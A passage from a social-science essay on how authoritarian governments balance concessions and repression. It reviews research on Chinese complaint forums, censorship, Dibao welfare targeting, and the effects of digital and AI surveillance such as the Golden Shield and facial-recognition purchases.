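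Dower and colleagues then tested whether seats in an assembly serve as a promise of future benefits. If they do, unrest should do more to bring benefits in districts without an assembly, where peasants have only their threats to rely on. They used the spread of rural schools to measure benefits and found the opposite. The relationship between unrest and new schools was more negative in districts without assemblies. They concluded that no existing model explained both this result and their earlier one.

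Officials may have been afraid to give power to rebellious peasants. In Solikamskii district, which had a history of large-scale unrest, the authorities gave landowning nobles more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In two quieter districts of Kazan province, they let peasants dominate the assembly. If so, the most rebellious groups get less power because the ruler does not trust them with it, whether or not they believe his promises.

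### Whether the ruler can find his opponents

Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats "the poor" as a single player. A real government faces a few determined opponents and many mildly dissatisfied people, and it often cannot tell them apart. The political scientist Xu Xu starts from this information problem in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021).

Xu argues that protests usually need both radicals to organise them and moderates to supply the numbers. If the ruler knew who the radicals were, he would arrest or harass them and leave everyone else alone. When he does not know, he can offer everyone benefits such as welfare or schools. These are too small to win over the radicals, but they may persuade enough moderates to stay at home.

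The ruler could also try to bribe the radicals individually. Xu thinks this rarely works, because radicals are expensive to bribe and neither side can credibly commit to the deal. The ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed, and the radicals may take the money and organise anyway. Other citizens may resent the special treatment and protest to get it themselves.

Xu makes this argument in words and tests its predictions with data from Chinese counties, but an example with invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose universal benefits cost 1,000 and reliably prevent unrest. Targeted repression costs only 200, but the ruler loses another 2,000 if the police miss the radicals. If p is the chance of finding them, the expected cost of repression is 200 + 2,000(1−p), which is less than the cost of benefits when p is above 0.6.

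Now suppose AI halves the cost of the benefits, perhaps because delivering them takes fewer officials. Repression is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 500, so p must be above 0.85.

| Chance of finding radicals (p) | Expected cost of repression | Cheaper choice if benefits cost 1,000 | Cheaper choice if benefits cost 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,200 | Benefits | Benefits |
| 0.7 | 800 | Repression | Benefits |
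| 0.9 | 400 | Repression | Repression |

Better monitoring makes repression more attractive to a ruler, while cheaper benefits make concessions more attractive. A government that finds radicals 70 percent of the time would switch from repression to benefits if the cost of benefits halved. If better surveillance then raised that rate to 90 percent, it would switch back. Predicting what a government that uses AI for both purposes will choose therefore requires knowing whether monitoring or the provision of benefits has improved more, and how much damage a missed radical would do.

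Cheaper benefits also help the ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If revolt would destroy half of income, and the budget that once bought citizens a payment worth 20 now buys one worth 40, concessions can prevent revolt when threats come in at least about 17 percent of years, down from 44 percent. The ruler's promises are no more reliable, but concessions work better because each payment is worth more while it lasts.

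Xu limits his theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income, since a ruler with plenty of such money has less need to choose between methods. Other rulers can also combine them. Bismarck insured workers and banned their party in the same decade, a combination that a simple comparison of concessions with repression leaves out. A government might also use its welfare office to find radicals, so that paying benefits makes repression easier.

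### What the calculations leave out

Both examples treat the ruler and his allies as one person. Real elites disagree, and some members may want to bring new groups into politics to gain an advantage over rivals. Acemoglu and Robinson considered this explanation for the British reform of 1867, when the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a wider extension of the vote than the one he had helped to defeat a year earlier. They doubted it partly because his party lost the next election, though they accepted that he may have had this aim and failed. Allies can also block concessions. The money for universal benefits might have to come from the army's budget, and a ruler who depends on a few generals, as selectorate theory would emphasise, could be overthrown for choosing the cheaper policy.

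The model also leaves out legitimacy. People in the examples compare incomes and do not care whether the government has a right to rule or governs well. Guriev and Treisman (2020) argue in *A theory of informational autocracy* that modern dictators survive mainly by convincing the public that they are competent. Answering a complaint quickly might then help the ruler far more than the sum he spent on it suggests, and a visible arrest might harm him more than the police budget shows. Some people also want a vote because they think they are entitled to one, and no payment in the model would replace it.

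Foreign pressure can make repression more costly. South Africa's white government faced sanctions and isolation in the 1980s, and Acemoglu and Robinson count these among the costs of repression. If sanctions added 300 to the cost of targeted repression in the second example, the ruler would have to find radicals 75 percent of the time, up from 60, before repression became cheaper than universal benefits. He might avoid some of that added cost by hiding the repression. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) includes a model in which repression carries an extra cost only when people can see it.

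Rulers also make mistakes. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, places Acemoglu and Robinson among the theorists who think elites choose democracy deliberately. His title suggests that elites can also bring about democracy by mistake. In the first example, a ruler who believed that revolt would destroy 60 percent of income would offer nothing. If the true figure were 55 percent, the citizens would revolt, even though a modest payment might have prevented it.

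A ruler is likely to misjudge public discontent most where he has used the most force. In what the political scientist Ronald Wintrobe called the "dictator's dilemma," repression silences people, so the ruler learns less about their discontent and becomes less secure. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) examines the idea formally and finds that a sufficiently repressive regime leaves both the ruler and his opponents unsure how popular he is. Xu sees a similar risk in digital surveillance. If people learn that their messages lead to arrests, they will hide their opinions better, and the chance of finding radicals may fall again. A ruler who had already cut benefits because his monitoring worked so well would then lack both the information it used to provide and the public's goodwill.

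## Which demands do authoritarian governments answer, and does answering them win support?

A ruler who hopes to calm people with concessions needs local officials to read complaints and decide what to do about them. Many Chinese county and city governments handle complaints partly through official websites, and researchers have tested them by writing in. The results show fairly clearly what prompts officials to reply, but much less clearly whether a reply makes anyone more loyal, partly because the researchers wrote as invented citizens and no real petitioner received the replies.

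### One request sent to 2,103 counties

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu looked for official web forums in 2,869 Chinese counties and city districts. They found 2,227 and managed to post on 2,103.

The writer in every post was an unemployed man asking the county's leaders to help his family get Dibao, the Minimum Livelihood Guarantee, which pays cash to households below an income that the local government sets. His wife had also lost her job, his mother was ill, his son had school fees to pay, and a neighbourhood committee had told him he was not eligible.

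The researchers randomly chose which counties received only this request and which received a longer version. In one longer version, the man wrote that people around him had the same problem and that, without help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In another, he warned that he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In a third, he said he was a longtime member of the Communist Party who had always followed its leadership. The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

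| What the man added | Replies | Share of posts answered | Share answered where anyone could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 166 of 519 | 32% | 21% |
| A hint of collective action | 221 of 525 | 42% | 32% |
| A threat to tell superiors | 215 of 531 | 40% | 26% |
| A claim of party loyalty | 190 of 528 | 36% | 25% |

Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and threatening to tell superiors raised it by 8. The difference between those two effects could easily be chance. The 4-point gain from claiming loyalty could also be chance, since the true effect might lie anywhere between a fall of about 2 points and a rise of about 10. But claiming loyalty did raise the reply rate in counties with active forums.

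Chen and colleagues put the ordinary reply rate at about one third, but Pan and Xu, in *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, give both that figure and 23 percent. The same 166 replies are about one third of the 519 plain requests that the researchers managed to post, and 23 percent of all 717 counties in that group, including 198 that had no forum or where posting failed. The first figure better measures how officials treat a message that reaches them. Jinwen Wu reran the analysis and found that the effects of the two threats fall to 7.7 and 6.8 percentage points when all counties are included.

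The experiment measured how much information officials gave in reply. The most helpful officials explained the income limit and told the man where to apply, while the least helpful replied that he had left out his address. The hint of collective action raised the share of counties that gave detailed information from 12.7 to 18.6 percent. But no family received any money, and no county changed its welfare policy. The researchers asked only for a written answer, to take up as little of the officials' time as possible. Officials who explain the rules may still reject a real family's application.

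### Why a mild threat works

Several people who read the draft messages thought the hint of collective action was too weak to have any effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that officials responded because protests can damage their careers, interrupt their chances to make money on the side, or create a lot of work. The experiment cannot separate these motives.

When officials replied, they were also more likely to do so publicly if the request hinted at collective action. They made 76 percent of those replies public, compared with 66 percent for the plain request and 64 percent for the threat to tell superiors. Chen and colleagues think that a public answer is the easiest way to reach other dissatisfied people when an official doesn't know who they are, and that an official would rather settle the matter quietly when one person threatens to complain higher up.

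Fewer than 5 percent of the forums displayed new posts immediately, so most officials could read a threat before other residents did. But when officials answered in public, the original message appeared with the reply. A neighbour who found the exchange could learn how to apply for Dibao, and might also notice what the man had written to get an answer.

A citizen can gain some power over a county official by threatening to report him to his superiors, but only because they might punish him. The same threat would not work against the top leaders, who have no superiors. In the terms used earlier, the county official is accountable to his superiors but only responsive to the public.

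The weak result for loyalty casts doubt on the assumption that Communist Party members are the regime's winning coalition, which is selectorate theory's term for the supporters a ruler has to reward. Party members who have to ask for welfare on a public website are probably not insiders, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the core supporters may be a much smaller group.

### Letters from people who threaten nothing

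Officials answered about a third of the posts that contained no threat, so fear of protest can't be the whole explanation. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, studied ordinary requests like these by sending 1,225 letters in 2012 and 2013 to "Mayor's Mailboxes", which let residents write to the government of a prefecture, the level above the county. The invented writers included unemployed people, migrant workers, graduates and entrepreneurs, who asked about welfare, the minimum wage, starting a business and taxes.

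Chinese mayors gave useful answers to 43 percent of the letters. In similar tests of American state legislators and members of Congress, the rate ranged from 19 to 57 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the mayors, because a prefecture has a large bureaucracy and often a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, while an American state legislator may have only a few staff. Some of the American letters also asked about politicians' opinions, which politicians are less willing to discuss than the rules for a benefit. Still, the results show that officials who never face a competitive election can answer routine mail about as reliably as many politicians who do.

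The writer's social position made little difference. Migrant workers got useful answers 46 percent of the time and recent graduates 45 percent. Prefectures with more strikes answered more often, as did those where industry and services made up more of the economy. Government revenue per person did not predict the quality of service once Distelhorst and Hou controlled for these differences. Strikes may not have caused the better service, because prefectures with many strikes could differ from others in unmeasured ways.

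Distelhorst and Hou argue that the government needs the information in letters, so it answers even people who could never organise a protest. Suppose, using invented figures, that solving a problem is worth 500 yuan to a resident and that writing a letter takes 50 yuan worth of her time. She will write only if she thinks the chance of success is more than 10 percent. If officials ignore too many letters, people stop sending them, and the government no longer learns which policies are failing.

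This partly solves the information problem. Chen and colleagues report that county leaders typically receive regular summaries of online complaints. But the summaries cover only grievances that people are willing to put in writing to the government, so a ruler who learns a great deal about late welfare payments could still know very little about who wants to remove him.

Officials may also favour some neighbourhoods without refusing the others. *Does Affluence Influence Authoritarian Responsiveness?*, a study of urban China, finds that officials handle some complaints from affluent areas faster, but that poorer areas do not get systematically worse results. It attributes the faster handling to pressure for efficiency and the fairly even results to concern about social stability.

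### Which posts the censors remove

Censorship also indicates what Chinese officials will tolerate. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011 for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They downloaded the posts before the censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared.

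Censors removed about 80 percent of the posts on three events that had brought people together or might do so: protests in Inner Mongolia, bombings over demolished homes in Fuzhou, and the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei. They removed about 10 percent of the posts on the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices. Whether the writer supported or attacked the government made no measurable difference in either group. For example, censors left up a post that accused the leaders of a named city of greed and immorality, but removed one about the Fuzhou bombings that praised the government's treatment of people who lost their homes.

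The censors even removed posts about gatherings that had nothing to do with opposition. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that its iodine would protect them from radiation. Censors deleted much of the discussion. On one local site, they deleted every post supporting an environmental campaigner, probably because he had a record of organising people, even though the central government supported him.

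King and colleagues found two exceptions. Censors deleted pornography and criticism of themselves at high rates whether or not anyone was organising.

Other scholars disagree about the motive. According to *Dilemma of Criticism*, some hold that the party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both accounts could explain the treatment of Ai Weiwei, because his arrest embarrassed the government and gave its critics a cause to gather around. The posts date from before Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, so they are weak evidence of how much criticism censors allow now.

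The kind of demand matters offline too. Xi Chen's *Civic and Noncivic Activism under Autocracy* summarises research showing that the Chinese state sharply distinguishes protests about material claims from other protests. Chen argues that the state also treats civic activism quite differently from other activism. A man who wants a welfare payment is therefore making one of the safer demands, as long as he only hints at joining with his neighbours.

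### Welfare for people who might cause trouble

Dibao is a good test of what happens after the reply, because many poor families do not receive it. A 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited by the South China Morning Post, found that only 20 to 30 percent of entitled households got the benefit. Local officials therefore have considerable choice about whom to help.

Pan's dissertation, *Buying Inertia* (2015), the basis for her later book *Welfare for Autocrats*, argues that Chinese officials use welfare partly to prevent disorder. Among equally poor families, those that officials think might disrupt public order have a better chance of getting help. The rules give officials enough discretion to do this. For example, a committee can count money from relatives as income and reject a family it doesn't expect to cause trouble, but advise a family it worries about to stop accepting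 such money while officials review its application.

In 2013 Pan's team visited 100 neighbourhoods in four cities and got answers from officials in 97. She used former prisoners as an example of people whom officials might want to keep quiet. She estimated a 55 percent chance that officials would name residents' complaints about Dibao welfare payments as a major problem where former prisoners received them, compared with 20 percent where they did not. The true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 64 points, because only 12 neighbourhoods reported such recipients. Payments to disabled people made no clear difference, which suggests that residents objected to who was getting the money rather than to welfare itself. In some neighbourhoods of Qingdao, residents complained that the state was rewarding criminals while ordinary citizens got nothing.

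These were complaints to officials, and Pan did not measure protests in the neighbourhoods she surveyed. Her conversations with officials there revealed no obvious difference in how often people protested. *Triggering Backlash*, a chapter of the later book, compares cities and uses social media posts to identify offline protests. Cities that gave more Dibao to targeted groups had more protests about welfare, and their residents trusted the political system less and thought less of the government's abilities. This fits the argument that favouritism creates resentment. But officials in a city that was already restless might have given more money to potential troublemakers, so the comparison does not show which came first.

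Another chapter, *Repressing with Social Assistance*, reports that this targeted welfare may not reduce protest and petitioning on average among the people it targets, although it can stop individuals from taking particular actions. This is partly because officials who provide assistance see recipients regularly and can watch them more easily.

Some recipients learn to ask for more. Pan recounts a case from Chen's 2012 study of petitioning (a different Chen from those cited above). In 2006 military veterans in a county in Jiangxi province petitioned together, and the county gave each of them 100 yuan a month in Dibao. When they petitioned again the next year, the county doubled the payment and promised to raise it by 15 percent every year. The veterans told Chen they had concluded that they would never get anything unless they petitioned together. In 2010 thousands of veterans gathered in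 the provincial capital, singing revolutionary songs and asking for benefits. A villager who had once worked for the government for six months saw a veteran succeed and began petitioning too.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens have to wait for a crisis, such as a war or a bad harvest, before they can threaten the ruler again. The veterans could make another threat without such a crisis, and each payment gave them another reason to do so. A few cases cannot show how often payments lead to further demands, because researchers are more likely to hear about people who kept petitioning than about people who accepted the money and stopped.

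### Does an answer win trust?

The most direct evidence that answering demands wins support comes from Lily Tsai's work on rural China. Chen and colleagues cite it as suggesting that people become more supportive of the regime when the government responds positively to their requests. They also cite a 2013 survey of 29 provincial capitals, in which about 10 percent of residents said they had complained or made a suggestion to local government. Of these, 55 percent said the government had helped resolve their problem. That is a fairly good record, but it does not measure what these residents thought of the government before they complained.

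Comparing people who got help with people who didn't can mislead, because those who received help may have had easier problems, better connections or a friendlier view of officials from the start. A more convincing test would use a lottery to decide which real complaints officials handled first. Researchers could then ask both groups about their trust in government and see who petitioned again. None of the experiments described here did this, and the Chinese studies used invented writers, so they couldn't measure whether a reply changed the writer's opinions.

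Beijing's 12345 hotline would be an obvious place to try it. Since 2019 the city has run the hotline under a reform whose name means roughly "respond to requests as soon as they arrive". The hotline handled nearly 9 million requests in 2020, according to *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, 2024). The city records each request, passes it to a district or neighbourhood office and later evaluates how that office handled it, using software for some of this work. These evaluations can affect local officials' promotions.

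A city official quoted in the state newspaper China Daily said that the share of complaints resolved rose from 53 to 97 percent in six years (Wang 2024). Beijing may well have become much better at resolving complaints, but officials whose careers depend on the hotline have a strong reason to record complaints as resolved. Even an accurate figure would not show whether residents trusted the government more.

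Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues interviewed 42 people, mostly local officials, so their evidence is about administration rather than public opinion. They found that the system put more pressure on frontline staff and produced "responsibility without accountability" for the central government. A resident might blame the neighbourhood office if a broken streetlight isn't fixed, but thank city leaders for making the office act if it is fixed quickly. If many people think this way, good service could win support for the leadership while failures do it little harm, but these interviews do not show that this happens.

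Outside China, local officials may have less reason to answer complaints. Beazer and Reuter (2019) argue in *Do Authoritarian Elections Help the Poor?* that appointed local officials in Russia have political incentives that harm public services. National leaders care mainly about controlling national elections, so they may overlook poor local government as long as local officials deliver votes. A Chinese county official has more to fear than these Russian officials from a protest or a report to his superiors. Whether an authoritarian government answers complaints therefore depends a lot on what its leaders demand from local officials.

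Complaint systems do not guarantee a government's survival either. Distelhorst and Hou mention channels for contacting officials in the Soviet Union, communist Bulgaria, Singapore and Egypt before its revolution. Of those four governments, only Singapore's is still in power. The other three might have fallen sooner without these channels, but the channels did not save them.

### The complaint forum and Marx's peasants

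Marx thought French peasants needed a master to represent them because each family lived and worked apart from the rest. Users of a complaint forum are in a similar position when each writes to the government about a private problem. Distelhorst and Hou describe such requests as "relatively atomized and unlikely to facilitate future collective action". Censors also remove many of the posts that people might use to organise. Bonaparte's government similarly made workers offers while restricting their organisations.

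Marx says the peasants gave Bonaparte most of his votes but got very little from his early measures. This fits the Chinese experiment, in which claiming loyalty achieved less than hinting at joint action. A ruler has little reason to spend money on people who will support him whatever he does.

The hint works because officials believe people might still organise. If a government made organising impossible, officials would lose that reason to answer letters, although they might still answer them for the information in them. Censorship and policing could then quiet the public and leave more of its requests unanswered.

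Marx was partly right that a ruler's gifts make enemies, but he expected the resentment to come from the groups that had to pay for them. Higher levels of government fund Dibao, and the angry people in the neighbourhoods Pan studied were residents who thought they deserved the benefit themselves or that someone else did not. Paying every eligible family would reduce some of that anger, but officials could then no longer favour people they considered dangerous. So far the anger has not done the government much harm. *Triggering Backlash* describes local administrators as skilled at defusing the protests, which have stayed small and local.

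## Does cheaper monitoring bring more concessions or fewer?

A government can learn more from surveillance than from a complaint website, including what people write to friends, where they travel and whom they meet. This used to take large numbers of informers and clerks, but software now does part of the work. A ruler might use the information to fix what makes people angry. He might also use it to find the few who could organise the rest, and then spend less on everyone else. The best evidence comes from China, where policing and political arrests increased after new surveillance systems arrived, though it is less clear that welfare suffered.

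### Hidden opinions and false reports

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that a government most people privately hate can still enjoy wide public support, because few want to be the first to oppose it openly. Such a government may look unshakeable and still fall after a minor shock, once some people speak out and others follow. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied the argument to the East European revolutions of 1989, which surprised leaders, participants and observers. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of communist rule so well that they misled one another about whether an uprising could succeed.

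An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten people dislike their government but differ in how many others must already be protesting before they will join. One will protest alone, two need two others, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. At first, one person protests and nobody joins. Then bread prices rise, and one of the people who needed two others now needs only one. He joins, the next person sees two protesters and follows, and soon all ten are in the street. Nobody watching the lone protester the day before the price rise could have predicted this.

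A ruler who knew how many companions each person needed before joining the protest could prevent it in two ways. He could subsidise bread until everyone needed one more companion, so that even the boldest stayed home. Or he could arrest the boldest, since no one else would start the protest, and save the cost of the bread. A ruler without this knowledge can still subsidise bread, but he doesn't know whom to arrest.

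Using force makes it harder for a ruler to learn what people really think, which is Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), he points out that a ruler can't find out whether people really admire him by threatening them or paying them vast sums. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done, but couldn't judge how well he played from the applause of people who had to applaud.

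Officials add another distortion. Putkaradze (2024), in a mathematical paper also titled *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models a ruler who corrects his policies in proportion to the shortfall his advisers report. If the plan calls for 100 tonnes of grain, the harvest is 80 and the advisers report 95, the ruler corrects for a shortfall of 5 instead of 20. The advisers keep lying because, if they told the truth after an identical harvest the next year, output would seem to have dropped by 15 and they would have to explain why. In the model, the ruler has effective control for a few months to a year, then the country deteriorates over many years while he believes he is doing a reasonable job. This result depends largely on the assumption that advisers never become more honest, and the system is more stable when Putkaradze relaxes it.

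Rulers could partly measure public discontent long before AI. According to the National Committee on United States–China Relations, Martin Dimitrov's book *Dictatorship and Information* argues that communist governments became good at this by using the party, the security services and internal journalism, meaning news reports written for officials. They needed the information to judge how much to repress and how much to concede, so AI would be improving an old system.

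### Two predictions

Some political scientists expected better information to bring more concessions, because a government that understood public opinion could adjust its policies to match. Xu expected the opposite, because a ruler who can identify the radicals can arrest them instead of paying for benefits that reach everyone. Welfare spending should rise where unrest is likely if governments use surveillance mainly to guide policy, whereas arrests and security budgets should rise while welfare lags if they use it mainly to identify opponents.

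In the model in Dragu and Lupu's *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2020), new technology leads to more preventive repression and a better chance that the government stops the opposition early, even though it also makes organising easier. Preventive repression means stopping opponents before they can organise, for example by tracking them or cutting off their communications. A government represses more when the opposition works harder, so making dissent easier provokes more repression. Making repression easier discourages dissent, because the opposition expects more repression and its efforts are less likely to succeed.

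If this is right, police may shoot or arrest fewer protesters because they are preventing protests from forming, rather than because they are treating protesters better. But the government in this model can choose only how much to repress. It cannot offer benefits, so the model can't be used to test whether repression would replace concessions. Xu used the budgets of Chinese counties to study that question.

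### What happened after the Golden Shield

In 1998, China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield, a national digital surveillance system. Its first phase connected local population databases across the country, including lists of residents the police considered a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports scanned identity cards, and software searched websites for signs of unrest. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

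The ability to stop petitioners at the station matters for concessions because Chinese county officials answered more welfare requests when the writer threatened to tell their superiors. Police who can stop petitioners weaken such threats, at least when people try to carry them out in person.

Xu compared counties in prefectures that completed the system early with counties in the rest, using the difference-in-differences method that Kersting applied to Bismarck's insurance. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures for their work on the first phase, which indicated that they had finished it by 2005. The other 280 finished later. Security spending in the two groups had followed roughly parallel trends before the system was complete.

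Counties with the completed system spent 11.6 percent more on public security than this comparison would predict. That figure is probably too high if places that already spent heavily on repression also finished early. When Xu adjusted for each county's spending in the previous year, the estimate fell to 3.6 percent, which Xu treats as a lower bound. A third method, which gave more weight to comparison counties whose earlier trends matched those of the early group, produced an estimate of 6.9 percent. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield from other funds, so equipment costs alone don't explain the increase. But the security budget covers police, prosecutors and courts, which also deal with ordinary crime.

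One weakness is that the awards may have gone to ambitious police forces that would have won larger budgets anyway. The spending records also end in 2007, only two years after the early prefectures finished.

Xu had a longer record and a better comparison for arrests. In the second phase, called the 3111 Initiative, the authorities installed networks of street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, which began using them in 2008, 2010 or 2012. Xu used a United States government commission's database of people detained in China for political reasons, taking the 4,531 entries from 2006 to 2017 that had enough detail. Pilot counties each detained an average of about 0.095 more people a year than they otherwise would have. The average county detained 0.13 a year, so this is an increase of about 73 percent, which Xu describes as almost a doubling. It amounts to about one more detention per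 county every ten years, or 63 a year across all the pilots.

The increase also appears outside the most heavily policed regions. Without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, the main estimate is slightly larger, although the more cautious one, which adjusts for the previous year's detentions, falls to 0.042. Earlier political arrests did not predict which counties became pilots, so the ministry does not seem to have chosen counties that already had more arrests.

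Human rights groups can count only the detentions they hear about. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* uses a formal model to show that observed repression may fall when total repression rises, because governments hide some of it. Digital surveillance might make hiding easier, since police who know whom to target can warn people quietly. In that case, the prisoner count would miss part of surveillance's effect on repression.

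### Did welfare pay for the police?

Xu found that welfare spending still grew in counties with the first-phase system, but more slowly. The table shows the estimated difference between what these counties spent or produced and what they would have spent or produced without surveillance. The spending figures run to 2007, and the others cover 2006 to 2017.

| Measure | Estimated difference | Could it easily be chance? |
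|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | 29 million yuan higher | No |
| Welfare spending | 31 million yuan lower | No |
| Agricultural spending | 10 million yuan lower | No |
| Education spending | 4 million yuan lower | Yes |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% lower | No |
| Grain output | 4.7% lower | No |
| Oil crop output | 10.8% lower | No |
| Cotton output | 12.1% lower | Possibly |
| Welfare centres and their beds | Almost none | Yes |
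| Primary and middle school pupils | Almost none | Yes |

The spending estimates are in yuan, so counties with very large budgets strongly influence them. The estimates still fit the prediction that a government with better information about its opponents spends less on the public. A simpler explanation is that the police took a larger share of a fixed budget. Xu doubts this because the combined shortfall in the three civilian budgets was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because part of the gap comes from the education estimate, which could be due to chance, and counties could have moved the rest of the money elsewhere, such as to development projects that help officials win promotion.

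The evidence from the camera networks is weaker. Four of the eight measures showed no clear effect, and three of the other four measure crops. Xu uses farm output as a proxy for government help to farmers, and argues that city cameras could hardly have affected harvests in any other way. But counties chosen for a city camera scheme might also have been losing farmland to construction faster than other counties. The fall in hospital beds is easier to interpret as a loss to the public, but it is small.

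The welfare figure also combines different kinds of co-optation. It includes pensions and insurance, which reach many people, and the subsistence payments that Pan found officials using to monitor potential troublemakers. Xu could not rule out that surveillance led officials to cut broad benefits while paying more to selected people.

The evidence that surveillance increased targeted repression is stronger than the evidence that it reduced concessions. Both come from older technology. The spending results concern databases, identity checks and keyword searches, and even the arrest data end in 2017, several years before governments could use modern language models. Benefits may since have become cheaper to provide too, which moved the ruler back towards concessions in the earlier numerical example.

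### Facial recognition and protest

Facial recognition is closer to what people now mean by AI surveillance. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether Chinese officials buy it in response to unrest and whether it works. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats (of a boycott, for example) from news coverage between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

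Security agencies bought more AI in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places with more unrest buy more AI and may continue to have more unrest afterwards. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using weather to predict unrest. Rain or thunder can keep potential protesters at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that leads people to protest. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose, from 18 weather measures, the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China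 on the same day. They could then test whether weather that usually favours protest had less effect where the police already owned a lot of AI.

Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on it where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the calmer prefectures simply had more modern governments.

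When the weather was average, police AI on its own made almost no difference, so these figures do not mean that AI cut all unrest by a quarter. The main estimate is also imprecise, and narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance unless the researchers adjust for population. Unlike the weather, police purchases are a choice, and a prefecture that bought AI might also have recruited more informers in the same year. The result held when Beraja and colleagues checked some alternative explanations, including past unrest and police hiring.

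They also did not measure concessions. Their count of unrest includes public demands for aid or a change of policy, so it would be as low in a town where people stopped making demands as in one where they got what they wanted.

The purchases also helped the companies. In the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. These firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts, in places with similar unrest, came from other public bodies. Access to large amounts of police data and steady income probably both helped. Spending on political control can therefore fund research that makes later monitoring better or cheaper, and foreign governments can buy some of the products.

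This gives the companies an interest in the security budget, much as Bonaparte's officials had an interest in their salaries. Beraja and colleagues suggest that it may also make the ruler's promises to the companies more believable, because he will not want to seize firms whose products he still needs. Welfare recipients have no such protection if the same products make him less afraid of them.

Software does not yet do all of this work. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in an interview (Cheung 2024, *Minxin Pei*) that China's real advantage lies in informers and state workers. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that more cameras and more human agents were each associated with fewer protests, but only the agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest.

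The agents patrol neighbourhoods, visit people on watch lists and try to settle disputes. In many neighbourhoods, they start each month with ten points, and supervisors cut their pay as they lose points. They lose one point for missing a visit or a patrol record, and two to five for failing to settle a complaint or prevent collective action. Agents therefore have good reason to get a resident's problem fixed, but also to frighten the resident if that is easier. Guo found that they did both, reassuring some people and sternly warning others.

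Monitoring by people can produce small concessions, because the person who hears a complaint has to do something about it, such as promising to send a plumber. A camera can only record an angry crowd. If a government replaced its agents with cameras to save money, it might make fewer of these concessions.

### When surveillance wears off or backfires

Surveillance may lose some of its power over time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys. New surveillance made people considerably more compliant at first, partly because they watched themselves and one another. The effect then faded, and strengthening the surveillance did not bring it back. Chen and Zhan think that people got used to the monitoring and reassessed the risk of breaking rules.

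Routine compliance is different from political loyalty, and someone who starts ignoring minor rules again may still be afraid to join a protest. But the arrest data show a similar pattern. By 2017, the pilot counties that had received cameras in 2012 were detaining no more people than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but could not test which explanation was right.

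Surveillance could even encourage dissent. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong models a government that does not know how unhappy people are and must decide whether to repress them. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can frighten them into silence. But if the government is watching, protest also alerts it to problems. Residents of a town with polluted water, for instance, might speak up because they know officials will notice.

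Public information gives people something to coordinate on. If everyone has read the same report about the water and complains at once, the government learns less about how angry each of them is. In the model, this leads to less repression on average. How well advanced surveillance works therefore depends on how much repression people expect. This theoretical result applies best where citizens think the government might respond with something other than arrests. The earlier finding that Chinese officials reply more often to hints of joint action suggests that some citizens have reason to think so.

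Other evidence from China suggests that surveillance keeps people quiet. In a later study, Xu (2023) combined experiments with a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 explosion in the port city of Tianjin, and found that digital surveillance reduced political participation. Xu also concluded that it can spread quickly without much resistance because it intrudes so little on daily life.

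Some people even welcome digital surveillance as a public service. When Guo showed survey respondents an official message about how it could help care for the elderly and children, support for expanding it rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. Few respondents came from ethnic minority regions such as Xinjiang, and about 46 percent had no interest in petitions or protests. Many therefore probably did not expect police attention, and the government could present cameras to them as a concession.

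### Can language models find out what people hide?

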